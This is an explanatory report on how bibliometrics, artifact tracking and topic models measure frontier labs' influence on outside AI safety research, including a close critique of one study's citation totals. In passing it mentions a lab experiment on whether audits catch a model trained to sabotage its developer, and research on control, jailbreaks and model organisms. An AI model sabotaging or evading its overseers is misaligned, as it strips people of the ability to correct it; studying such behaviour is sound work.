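# Measuring frontier labs' influence on outside AI safety research: citations, artifact use and topic models

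## What counts as influence, and what traces it leaves

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also publish research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and release some of the tools and data behind it. Many people read, cite and build on this work when doing outside safety research, meaning AI safety work led by people who don't work for a frontier lab. Attempts to measure the labs' influence rely mostly on bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. Researchers count citations and downloads, map who cites whom and who writes together, and sort papers by subject to see which subjects grow.

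### What the labs release

Labs still publish much of their work as papers, but a good deal of their output never reaches a journal or conference. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for example, carries both software announcements and experiments, such as a test of whether the company's audits would catch a model trained to sabotage it. This is grey literature, a term for anything issued outside journals, conferences and preprint servers. It also includes system cards, the testing reports that labs publish with new models.

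Other releases, called artifacts, are meant more for use than for reading. They include datasets, benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule), code libraries, and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone with the hardware run the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a free set of tools for examining the inner workings of Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights the company had already made public. The company said it released the tools to accelerate AI safety research. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a program that tests how a language model behaves across many simulated conversations. Three months later, the company reported in *Petri 2.0* (2026) that a range of research efforts had adopted it, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. So the labs want this kind of influence and sometimes advertise it.

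Frontier labs also support outside researchers in ways that don't involve a public release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists several in its *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025): Anthropic's fellowship, mentors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind for MATS (a training programme for new safety researchers), about $1,000 of free model use per researcher from Anthropic or OpenAI, and $10 million in grants that OpenAI announced in 2023. A mentor or a grant can change what a young researcher works on without leaving a dataset to download or a paper to cite.

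### Why anyone wants to know

Part of the worry concerns evidence for regulation. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), technology research differs from most sciences because the companies that the results might restrict generate and control the data, and have long paid for much of the research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) add in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that a company has economic reasons not to study in public the harms its own products cause. If outside researchers take their questions from the companies, those harms may go unstudied outside the companies too.

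Prestige may have a similar effect. One of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) complained of a general belief that "the AI labs have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about". That is one person's impression, and such a belief would be hard to measure.

Dependence on the labs can also be good. A shared benchmark saves dozens of groups from building their own and makes their results comparable. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that some safety research has to happen on frontier systems. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a report on the web forum LessWrong, sets out this position. If it is right, outsiders who follow the labs' lead may be following the people with the best view of the problem. Whether heavy influence is welcome depends on the kind of influence, and the literature uses that one word for several things.

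### Four meanings of influence

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) points out in its review of earlier work that most studies of large technology companies' influence on AI research equate influence with the share of papers that carry a company's name. That share measures how much the companies write. Strauss and colleagues use citation totals. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks, uses five measures of influence, including citation count, citations per day since release, and the number of scientific fields in which a paper has had an effect.

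An outside researcher may know a lab's work, cite it, use it, or choose her research question because of it. A citation takes one line in a reference list, and researchers may cite work to acknowledge a debt, to be courteous or to disagree. Using the work means running an experiment on the lab's dataset or model. Only choosing a question because of the lab's work counts as steering, which means causing outside researchers to work on questions they would not otherwise have chosen.

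These do not always happen in order. People cite papers they have barely read and use tools without naming them. Use can also be extensive without any steering. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, drew on nine datasets, including GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A study of lab influence that counts artifacts would correctly score this as use of an OpenAI release, but it would be odd to conclude that a set of arithmetic questions had led anyone to work on safety.

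Some people do claim that labs steer outside research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out, part by part, what a neural network computes) misguided. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that he attributes the surge to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He may be right, but he names two causes, the views of a lab's leaders and the preferences of funders, and neither is a release that anyone could look up in a database.

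### One release, followed outward

Suppose a frontier lab publishes a paper in March on whether chat models admit their mistakes when users point them out, along with a dataset of 3,000 test conversations called Concede. The lab, paper and dataset are invented, but the places that would hold them are real.

The lab posts the paper on arXiv, a free server where researchers have shared preprints (papers made public before or without peer review) since 1991. Moderators check that a submission is on topic, but nobody referees it. In the autumn the lab submits the same paper to a conference through OpenReview, the website that several large machine-learning conferences use to collect submissions and display reviews. The lab puts the code on GitHub, which hosts software projects. Users there can "star" a project, which bookmarks it publicly, or "fork" it, which gives them their own copy to alter.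 The lab puts the conversations on Hugging Face, a site for datasets and model weights that shows a running count of recent downloads for each.

Then come the indexes that count references:

- OpenAlex is a free catalogue of papers, authors and institutions that anyone can download whole, which suits it to large studies, though it lacks papers that exist only on a company's website.
- Semantic Scholar is a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Its software extracts the references from papers and guesses whether a citation concerns background, methods or results.
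- Google Scholar casts the widest net, taking in theses and files on personal web pages, but it offers no bulk download of its records.
- Scopus is a subscription database from the publisher Elsevier, limited mainly to journals, books and conference proceedings that pass a selection process.

A paper's citation count is the number of works in one of these indexes that cite it. The lab's paper will therefore have four counts on the same day, probably all different. The indexes also record affiliations, the institutions that authors list under their names. A program that sorts papers into "lab" and "outside" has little other information to use.

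An outside researcher, a doctoral student in Utrecht, sees a post about the paper and mentions it to her supervisor. She now knows the work, but there is no public record of that. If she opened the lab's web page, the lab's server logged a visit, but outsiders cannot see the log. A week later she downloads Concede. The download count on Hugging Face goes up, but it doesn't show who she is or why she wants it. She tries the conversations on a small model, finds them too easy and deletes them. She used Concede briefly, and the only sign of that is the one download.

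A group in Seoul leaves a much clearer record. They run Concede as one of six tests, to check that their new training method does not make models defensive. They name the dataset in their methods section and cite the lab's paper. Some conferences now require such a record, which would help anyone studying reuse if every paper included one. In the checklist attached to *ThinkSafe*, the researchers have to say whether they credited the creators of everything they borrowed. They name four models and nine datasets and state that they cited the original papers for all of them. Under the accompanying guidelines, they should also give the version of each item.

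Meanwhile, a group in Toronto copies 400 of the conversations into a larger benchmark drawn from a dozen sources. The benchmark becomes popular, and papers that use it usually cite only the Toronto group. The lab's material is now widely used, but its citation count has stopped rising.

A tool's origin at a frontier lab can become harder to trace for legitimate reasons. The code for Petri 2.0 was in a GitHub account called "safety-research", which doesn't name a company. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. Researchers who start using Petri next year will be using a tool that began at a frontier lab,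 but a count that sorts artifacts by current owner will list it under a nonprofit.

The remaining kind of influence is on the choice of question. The student in Utrecht had planned a thesis chapter on medical chatbots, but after the spring she drops it to study how models respond to correction, because the lab's paper made the subject look open and important. A postdoctoral researcher in Lisbon started almost the same study in January, before the lab had published anything, and adds a reference to the lab's paper on the night of the deadline. Both papers appear in November with the same subject and the same reference. The lab influenced only the student's choice, but nothing in arXiv, OpenAlex or the other records distinguishes the two cases. Her introduction might mention what prompted the work.

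A researcher in Nairobi planned to study how models admit error, but chose another topic after seeing that a lab with a hundred times his computing budget had already studied it. The lab changed what he works on, but he doesn't cite its work or download its artifacts, so he looks the same in the data as researchers who never considered the subject.

### From a pattern to a cause

Suppose the number of preprints about models and their mistakes triples over the next year. A topic model, a statistical method that groups documents by the words or meanings they share, would detect the growing cluster without using references. This growth is the only trace that steering reliably leaves, but it can have many other causes. A chatbot's refusal to admit an error may have made the news in February, a foundation may have announced grants on the subject in April, or a new open model may have made the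 experiments cheap in May. The lab may even have chosen the subject because outsiders were already moving towards it; Strauss and colleagues note that universities often establish the concepts that company researchers later refine.

The surge followed the release, so the two are correlated. Calling the release a cause is a claim about what outside researchers would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. Some research designs can estimate this by comparing topics that a release touched with similar topics that it did not, but a simple count cannot.

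Published work sometimes infers influence without adequate evidence. Strauss and colleagues conclude that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now "drive AI's research agenda", and support this in the same sentence with the labs' citation totals. In a footnote, they say they do not explore the interplay between academic and corporate research, which is where any such influence would have to appear. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the subjects that companies themselves write about as evidence of an impact on safety research. Those subjects show what company staff study, but not whether anyone outside has followed them.

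No published study appears to trace lab releases into outside safety papers. Such a study would need a dated list of releases, a set of outside work from before and after each one, a record of how each paper used the release, and an estimate of what the researchers would otherwise have done. Several projects have built one or two of these pieces for other purposes. The LessWrong report on safety and AI progress covers 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, but it scores how far each depended on the capability of frontier models, not whose question it pursued. Its author states that the results are descriptive and estimate no causal effect. *A genealogy of AI safety* sets 323 dated events in the field's history beside yearly counts of arXiv papers on each subject. This is close to the data that a study of timing would need, but the counts measure attention to a whole subject, not responses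 to any one release. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps a network of 6,442 papers to examine the split between safety and ethics researchers.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a social science study of co-authorship in 200 safety papers, seriously considered adding citations but decided against it. It found no convincing way to weight citations by age in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints, and it judged the meaning of a citation much more ambiguous than that of a shared byline. It also explained that its subject was the structure of collaboration rather than influence.

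## Which papers are counted and who gets the credit

To trace lab releases into outside safety papers, researchers first need a corpus, the set of papers to count. Researchers have assembled several for AI safety, and for 2017 to 2022 the largest holds more than a hundred times as many papers as the smallest. Google ranks first in one corpus and joint eighteenth in another.

### What counts as safety research

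The biggest corpus belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The count uses the broad definition in ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, which covers any research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects once deployed. That includes research on alignment with human intentions, biased data, explainability and user training.

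ETO's staff applied the definition by hand to a sample of articles. They then wrote simple rules, many of them keyword searches, and kept those with at least 74% precision, meaning at least 74% of the articles a rule picked out were about safety. They used the rules to label a much larger set, trained a classifier on that set, and ran it on every English-language AI article in their database. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes includes articles that aren't about safety, and asks readers to treat the totals as estimates.

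ETO leaves out research agendas, and its guidelines weigh against including papers that mainly define questions for future work. This is sensible for most purposes, but a lab that wants outsiders to take up a question may well publish an agenda. Anyone using this corpus to look for labs steering outside research would therefore miss some of the most direct attempts.

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used a much simpler test. They searched Scopus for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and kept 608 documents published between 1995 and June 2025. A paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) isn't in their corpus unless it uses one of the two phrases in one of those fields. Some papers that qualify have little to do with AI safety, such as the fifteenth most cited, a review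 of methods for monitoring the batteries of electric aircraft.

The newest of the three, the AI Safety Research Tracker, covers only papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its makers describe it in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The classes were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. AI safety meant risks from frontier models and from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend). The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

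The Tracker has only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, about 0.7% of the papers the conferences accepted in those years. Much of what ETO counts as safety, such as work on bias, would fall into one of the Tracker's other classes. The Scopus corpus is closer to the Tracker in size but shares few papers with it. Only 17 of its documents come from the NeurIPS proceedings, and eight from the series that publishes the ICML proceedings.

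These choices affect which institutions appear to lead. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which updates ETO's first count and covers about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the top producers of safety research. In the Scopus corpus, the University of Louisville and the University of Oxford lead with 25 papers each. Google and DeepMind, counted separately, have seven each, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in the table, whose lowest count is seven. Louisville's position seems to depend on Roman Yampolskiy, who works there and whom Azmi and colleagues credit with 25 papers. They also list the university's engineering school as a separate institution with 16.

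Rankings can be unstable even when the definition stays the same. In ETO's first release, Google led only among highly cited articles. A year later, Google led in total output and Carnegie Mellon led among highly cited articles. The field may have changed that quickly, but ETO describes its figures as fuzzy, and small differences between leading institutions probably don't mean much.

The field can also be defined by motive. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* collects work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. One of its compilers said in a discussion of the database that he would probably now leave out some papers by Hendrycks. He thought the work was good, but believed it would have happened even if nobody did research for the sake of transformative AI safety. A claim of steering requires the same kind of counterfactual judgement, though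 this one rests on one person's opinion. The compilers found papers mainly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by following the references in review articles. This method will tend to miss people with no ties to those organisations, and so make the organisations look like a larger part of the field.

### Growth in the Tracker, and its errors

The Tracker is the most useful of these corpora for studying the labs' recent influence because it runs into 2026 and records who was behind each paper. It shows very fast growth.

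| Year | Classed as safety | Out of all accepted | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers. Next come alignment training, which tries to make models behave as intended (457); adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to cause errors (298); red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults (286); safeguards (199); and scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people can't easily check (164). The other eleven subdomains have 267 papers in total. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain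 from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

The Tracker has very few papers on some subjects that safety researchers discuss a lot. It has nine on control, which is about limiting the damage from a model that may be working against its operators, and five on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Its makers say that much safety research comes out as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and that their corpus shows how safety is entering mainstream AI research, not the whole safety field. An idea that spread from a lab's blog to other blogs and workshops might take years to appear in the corpus, or might never appear.

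The makers acknowledge that the line between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. They revised their instructions to the model until they thought the results were fair. They publish its reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look for mistakes, but they don't report how often the model was wrong. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) did more checking in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, which used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences by how well each documented its experiments. They tuned their instructions against papers that people had already labelled, then checked 160 randomly chosen results by hand.

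The lack of an error rate matters most for interpretability, because a separate class, explainable AI, also concerns why a model does what it does. An abstract that mentions "mechanistic interpretability" is probably more likely to be put in the safety class than one that describes a similar experiment as "explainability". Anthropic often uses the first term. If outsiders adopted a lab's vocabulary without changing their experiments, the number of papers counted as safety would rise, and it would look as if researchers had moved to a new subject when the lab had only changed how they described their work.

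### One paper, several possible owners

After classifying the papers, the Tracker's makers searched the full text of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They looked at the authors' affiliations on the first page and at the beginning of the acknowledgments, and had a language model check each match. They used the results to produce two rankings.

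The first ranking credits each paper to the organisation that presumably led the work. The MATS training programme comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The second ranking credits each paper to every organisation affiliated with it, which gives Google DeepMind 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. DeepMind's staff therefore took part in at least 65 papers that the first ranking credits to another organisation. Together, the three labs appear on at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the corpus, since some papers may have staff from more than one of them.

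Suppose a paper has five authors: a MATS fellow who led the project, three people from a university, and a DeepMind employee who supervised the fellow. Who gets credit for the paper depends on the attribution rule.

| Credit rule | MATS | University | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole paper to the leading organisation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole paper to every affiliation (full counting) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
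| Paper divided by share of authors (fractional counting) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first rule shows who ran the project, the second who took part, and the third roughly how much of the work each institution did. Azmi and colleagues note that full counting can exaggerate the weight of institutions that collaborate a lot, and they used fractional counting for their maps of co-authorship. Strauss and colleagues use it for their citation totals. But fractional counting assumes that every author contributed equally. The supervisor in the example may have suggested the question, in which case a fifth of a paper is far too little credit if the aim is to measure steering.

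The Tracker's rules also treat companies differently from other organisations. A company counts as the leader only if its own authors led the paper, so a single DeepMind co-author among university researchers does not make it a DeepMind paper. A fellowship programme can count as the leader even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgments. The Tracker's makers say in a footnote that they deliberately made the classifier lenient with organisations that aren't companies. It assigned some papers to Mila because a member had co-authored or mentored them, but did not do this for Anthropic or DeepMind. MATS leads DeepMind by only six papers, so it might well lose first place under slightly different rules.

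Fellowships are harder to classify because it isn't obvious whether a fellow is an insider or an outsider. The Tracker credits papers from the Anthropic Fellows programme to Anthropic and papers by MATS fellows to MATS, a nonprofit, but some MATS mentors work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Two fellows could therefore study the same question under Anthropic supervisors, and one paper would be credited to Anthropic and the other to MATS. The MATS fellow would probably count as an outside researcher because no lab employs them. Yet a fellow whose mentor at a lab proposed the project is a much clearer case of a lab shaping someone's choice of question than a stranger who cites one of its papers.

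Mentoring is also recorded unevenly. Some mentors become co-authors, some are thanked, and some may not be mentioned. The makers of the Tracker estimate that they missed about 10% of organisational affiliations, and they say they could have missed credits deep in an appendix. For ordinary preprints, even the authors' employers can be hard to identify. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) looked at AI preprints on arXiv from 2021 to 2025. Papers with both academic and industry authors were only about a quarter to a third as common as they would have been if authors had teamed up at random. But a good number of the papers with unknown affiliations turned out to be such collaborations. A study that treats every paper without a company's name as outside work would therefore misclassify some of the labs' own collaborations.

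### What a missing affiliation means

The Tracker also reports how many safety papers have a connection to any safety organisation or funder on its list. In 2019, 5 of 9 did. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable full text did, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a useful baseline, but the totals across all years also suggest a decline. About 600 of some 2,300 papers have such a connection, which means that roughly a third of those from before 2026 did.

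The makers conclude that most of the field's growth now comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety community. On this reading, safety has become a normal subject in machine learning, and people work on it without a grant, fellowship or job from the organisations that once dominated it. Many of the connected papers also have no link to a lab. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, is acknowledged in 120 papers, more than have a Google DeepMind affiliation, so if outside researchers are following anyone's lead, it may be a funder's.

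But the labs may still have strongly influenced the 804 unconnected papers from 2026. A doctoral student with no outside funding can test a new attack on OpenAI's models, use a lab's dataset and pick the topic because a lab's paper made it famous, and her paper will have no connection in the Tracker. The growth might even have happened because the labs made safety a respectable subject. Then the share of connected papers would fall because the labs' influence had spread beyond the people they employ, train or fund.

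I can't see how to decide between these readings from affiliations alone. The makers suggest studying citation networks next, for example to see whether papers from safety organisations cite independent ones. To measure lab influence, it would be more useful to look at how often the 804 papers cite or use lab work, and whether that has changed since 2019.

### Blog posts that no conference corpus contains

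*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) is an attempt to measure the labs' own output directly. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic surprised the author, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety.

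Readers soon found a likely reason: the author had collected posts from Anthropic's main research page, but the company publishes much of its safety work only on its alignment blog. The missing posts covered a joint exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and an open copy of a model organism that outsiders could study. The author accepted the correction and said the count would need a second version. Another reader pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look small. The labs also keep most of their work on improving language models private, so safety's share of their published work is weak evidence of how they divide their effort.

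Lists compiled by hand have similar problems. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* used human reviewers to check categories suggested by GPT-4o, but a reader still said that interpretability papers from Google DeepMind were missing. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* asked readers to report omissions and disputes over credit. Its compiler had hoped to have safety researchers score each paper so that he could compare the labs on quality as well as quantity, but he dropped the idea because he expected scorers to be hard to find.

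These gaps affect outside work too. Much of it appears on forums and personal blogs, and *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* had not yet found a good way to add such posts to its database. Strauss and colleagues took their papers from OpenAlex, and their dataset has similar gaps. When an outsider's blog post responds to a lab's blog post, the corpora above probably include neither, though new ideas may spread fastest through such exchanges.

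### Labs that publish less

Frontier labs may also be publishing less. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024 that leading AI firms were asking staff to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. In June 2026 The Information described a billionaire's campaign for open academic research as a reaction to frontier companies cutting back on their own open research. Neither report quantifies the change.

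*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that the percentage of industry-funded papers had fallen by 14% since 2020, while other researchers engaged with industry-funded work more. The study suggests that large companies no longer need top conferences to get attention and citations. If so, a lab could publish fewer papers while its influence grows.

In a July 2026 preprint, John Ioannidis and his colleagues at Stanford examined 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of them had never led a paper, and the whole group led only 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received 39.4% of the group's citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers. The preprint doesn't show whether the companies used to publish more,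 and its sample leaves out Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed company.

The researchers counted a paper only if a company employee was its first or corresponding author, and they did not track blog posts or technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face says in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) that many AI companies prefer those formats because journals are too slow for them. He thinks the important question is whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check and extend its work. A company that did so without publishing any papers would score zero in this study.

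Labs have also become less open about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. This limits which questions outsiders can study, whatever the labs publish about safety.

These figures don't separate safety papers from the rest, and safety papers may not follow the same pattern. One reader of the January count thought many labs were still good about publishing safety work when it was commercially useful, but the person who made the count knew safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seemed to find it harder to get permission to publish. Both are impressions, and a yearly count of each lab's safety papers and posts, including those on alignment blogs, would be better evidence.

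Some outside work may stay unpublished for similar reasons. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about their systems. If an evaluator agreed to drop a finding, the lab would have influenced outside safety research in a way that a corpus of published papers would not show.

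## Citation totals for lab and university safety papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss and colleagues, is the main source of citation totals for the labs' safety research. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They found 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

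The researchers mainly wanted to know whether companies study the harm their products do once people are using them. The citation totals were secondary, but they are the basis for the researchers' claim that frontier labs drive the research agenda.

The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026. The number of papers, the eleven institutions and the dates are the same in the journal abstract. The most visible change is that Strauss and colleagues now write of "risk and reliability" papers and "frontier" companies. The journal abstract has no citation totals, so the totals below are from the preprint.

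### Where the papers and citations came from

Strauss and colleagues began with OpenAlex, searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex listed no Anthropic papers, probably because of a labelling problem, since it includes most of arXiv, where Anthropic's researchers often post. To fill the gap, they collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including blog posts, and added the records for those two companies from *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*. They left out that project's Google DeepMind records. They also collected nothing from Meta's website, and say this probably makes the companies' impact look smaller than it is.

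As a result, anything that Anthropic or OpenAI published as research counts as generative AI research in the study, while a paper from Google DeepMind or Stanford counts only if its title or abstract contains one of the search terms. A safety post by Google DeepMind that isn't in OpenAlex doesn't count. Poleg warns in *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* that missing or revised affiliation records in OpenAlex can also alter the share of past papers that appears to come from companies.

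To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "control", "testing" and "evaluation". About half passed. They then asked an OpenAI language model whether each remaining paper concerned safety or reliability, and it rejected most of them. The researchers identify this model as o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini in different parts of their paper, and they don't report how often it was wrong.

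The citation counts came from Google Scholar. A program searched for each paper by title, allowing for small differences in wording, and found no count for 43 papers.

The researchers then applied fractional counting to citations as well as papers. Suppose a paper has 200 citations and ten authors, three at OpenAI, five at Stanford and two at the University of Toronto. OpenAI gets credit for 0.3 of a paper and 60 citations, and Stanford for 0.5 of a paper and 100 citations. Toronto isn't one of the eleven institutions, so the other 40 citations don't appear in any total. An author with two employers counts for only one, and the eleven institutions take priority, so someone with posts at Toronto and Google counts as a Google author.

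Fractional counting, which credits a lab with only its share of each paper, reduces the 9,439 papers to about 5,100, largely because many co-authors worked elsewhere. A lab with a 0.3 share of a paper cited 200 times gets 60 citations instead of all 200. This doesn't change the average for that paper, since 60 citations divided by 0.3 of a paper is still 200.

### All generative AI papers

The table covers all of the generative AI papers, including those on safety, after this adjustment.

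| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| **All five companies** | **1,527** | **119,845** | **78** |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
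| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| **All six universities** | **3,578** | **78,858** | **22** |

The companies have about one and a half times as many citations as the universities, from fewer than half as many papers. That lead depends on Google DeepMind, which has 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined. The other four companies together have 50,392, well below the universities' total. The DeepMind figure includes citations to all of Google's papers, because the researchers counted the two together.

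OpenAI and Anthropic lead on average citations but not on total citations. OpenAI has fewer total citations than Stanford, and Anthropic has fewer than every university except New York University. Their papers get far more citations each, as one would expect of organisations that publish little and choose carefully what to publish. Meta's position fits the findings of *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), which compared AI companies with one another and found that Google, OpenAI and Meta led on various measures of citation impact.

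### Safety papers alone

Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities. For generative AI papers as a whole, only Google DeepMind had more than every university.

The researchers name the labs in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, which appears to be the descending order of their safety citation totals. In the table, Anthropic has 8,127 citations for all of its work, so its safety papers can't have more than that. If the labs are listed by total, Google DeepMind's safety papers must have fewer, which would be less than 12% of its citations.

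The language model also sorted the safety papers into eight categories, one for each paper:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before deployment
- risks and model traits after deployment
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents, which act with some independence
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

The labs' lead comes mainly from alignment and from testing and evaluation. Ethics and bias make up a much larger share of the universities' citations than of the companies'. After the adjustment for authorship, the universities wrote 438 safety papers and the companies 255, though Google DeepMind wrote more than any single university. Safety papers made up about 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

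The borders between the categories are uncertain. The category for risks after deployment is meant to include sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily. But the classifier put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion in alignment and other categories, and some of them were relatively well cited. The researchers noticed this and counted papers on such risks separately by keyword. By that count, only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 217 (6%) of the universities' papers.

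The researchers also tested whether companies' papers are more likely to be among the most cited 1% once subject is taken into account. They used a logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If *p* is the probability that a paper reaches the top 1%, their model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + subject + group + (subject × group)

Here the subject is one of the eight safety categories or none, and the group is company or university. The last term in the model lets the companies' advantage differ by subject. Because the model has a separate term for every combination of subject and group, its estimates equal the share of papers in each combination that reached the top 1%. The probability rises from at most 1% or 2% for university papers to as much as 9% for company papers. The researchers call this a 4.5-fold increase in the odds, but 4.5 is the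 ratio of the two probabilities, 9% and 2%, and the odds rise slightly more.

The 9% can't apply to company papers as a whole. The top 1% of 9,439 papers is about 94 papers, which would be less than 4% of the companies' 2,540 papers (counted whole, before the adjustment) even if all 94 came from companies. The figure can't apply to the companies' 2,157 non-safety papers either, because 9% of those would be 194. It presumably belongs to one of the eight safety categories. The companies have 383 safety papers, or about 48 per category on average, and 9% of 48 is about four papers. An estimate based on so few papers could change a lot if the researchers had missed one or two.

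### How firm the totals are

Strauss and colleagues say in a footnote that their data seem to omit the 2022 InstructGPT paper, which described how OpenAI used people's judgements of a language model's answers to train it to follow instructions. They say the paper has about 13,000 citations and that all its authors were from OpenAI, so fractional counting would credit the company with all of the citations. Including the paper would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700.

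If InstructGPT were counted, OpenAI would have far more citations than Stanford, instead of slightly fewer. OpenAI's average would rise from 278 citations per paper to about 480, and InstructGPT would account for 42% of its total. The labs' ranking by safety citations would also change. InstructGPT almost certainly belongs in the alignment category, so OpenAI would have at least 13,000 citations for safety papers, while Anthropic has at most 8,127.

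The omission of InstructGPT shows a weakness in how the researchers matched papers to citations. Their data included OpenAI's announcement, "Aligning language models to follow instructions", but with no citation count. Researchers elsewhere cite the paper, which has a different title. Labs often announce papers in blog posts with simpler titles, so searching by title could easily miss citations in other cases too. InstructGPT is probably not the only case. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 also falls within the study's dates and has tens of thousands of citations on Google Scholar, more than the study gives the whole company. The researchers must have missed it or recorded far too low a number.

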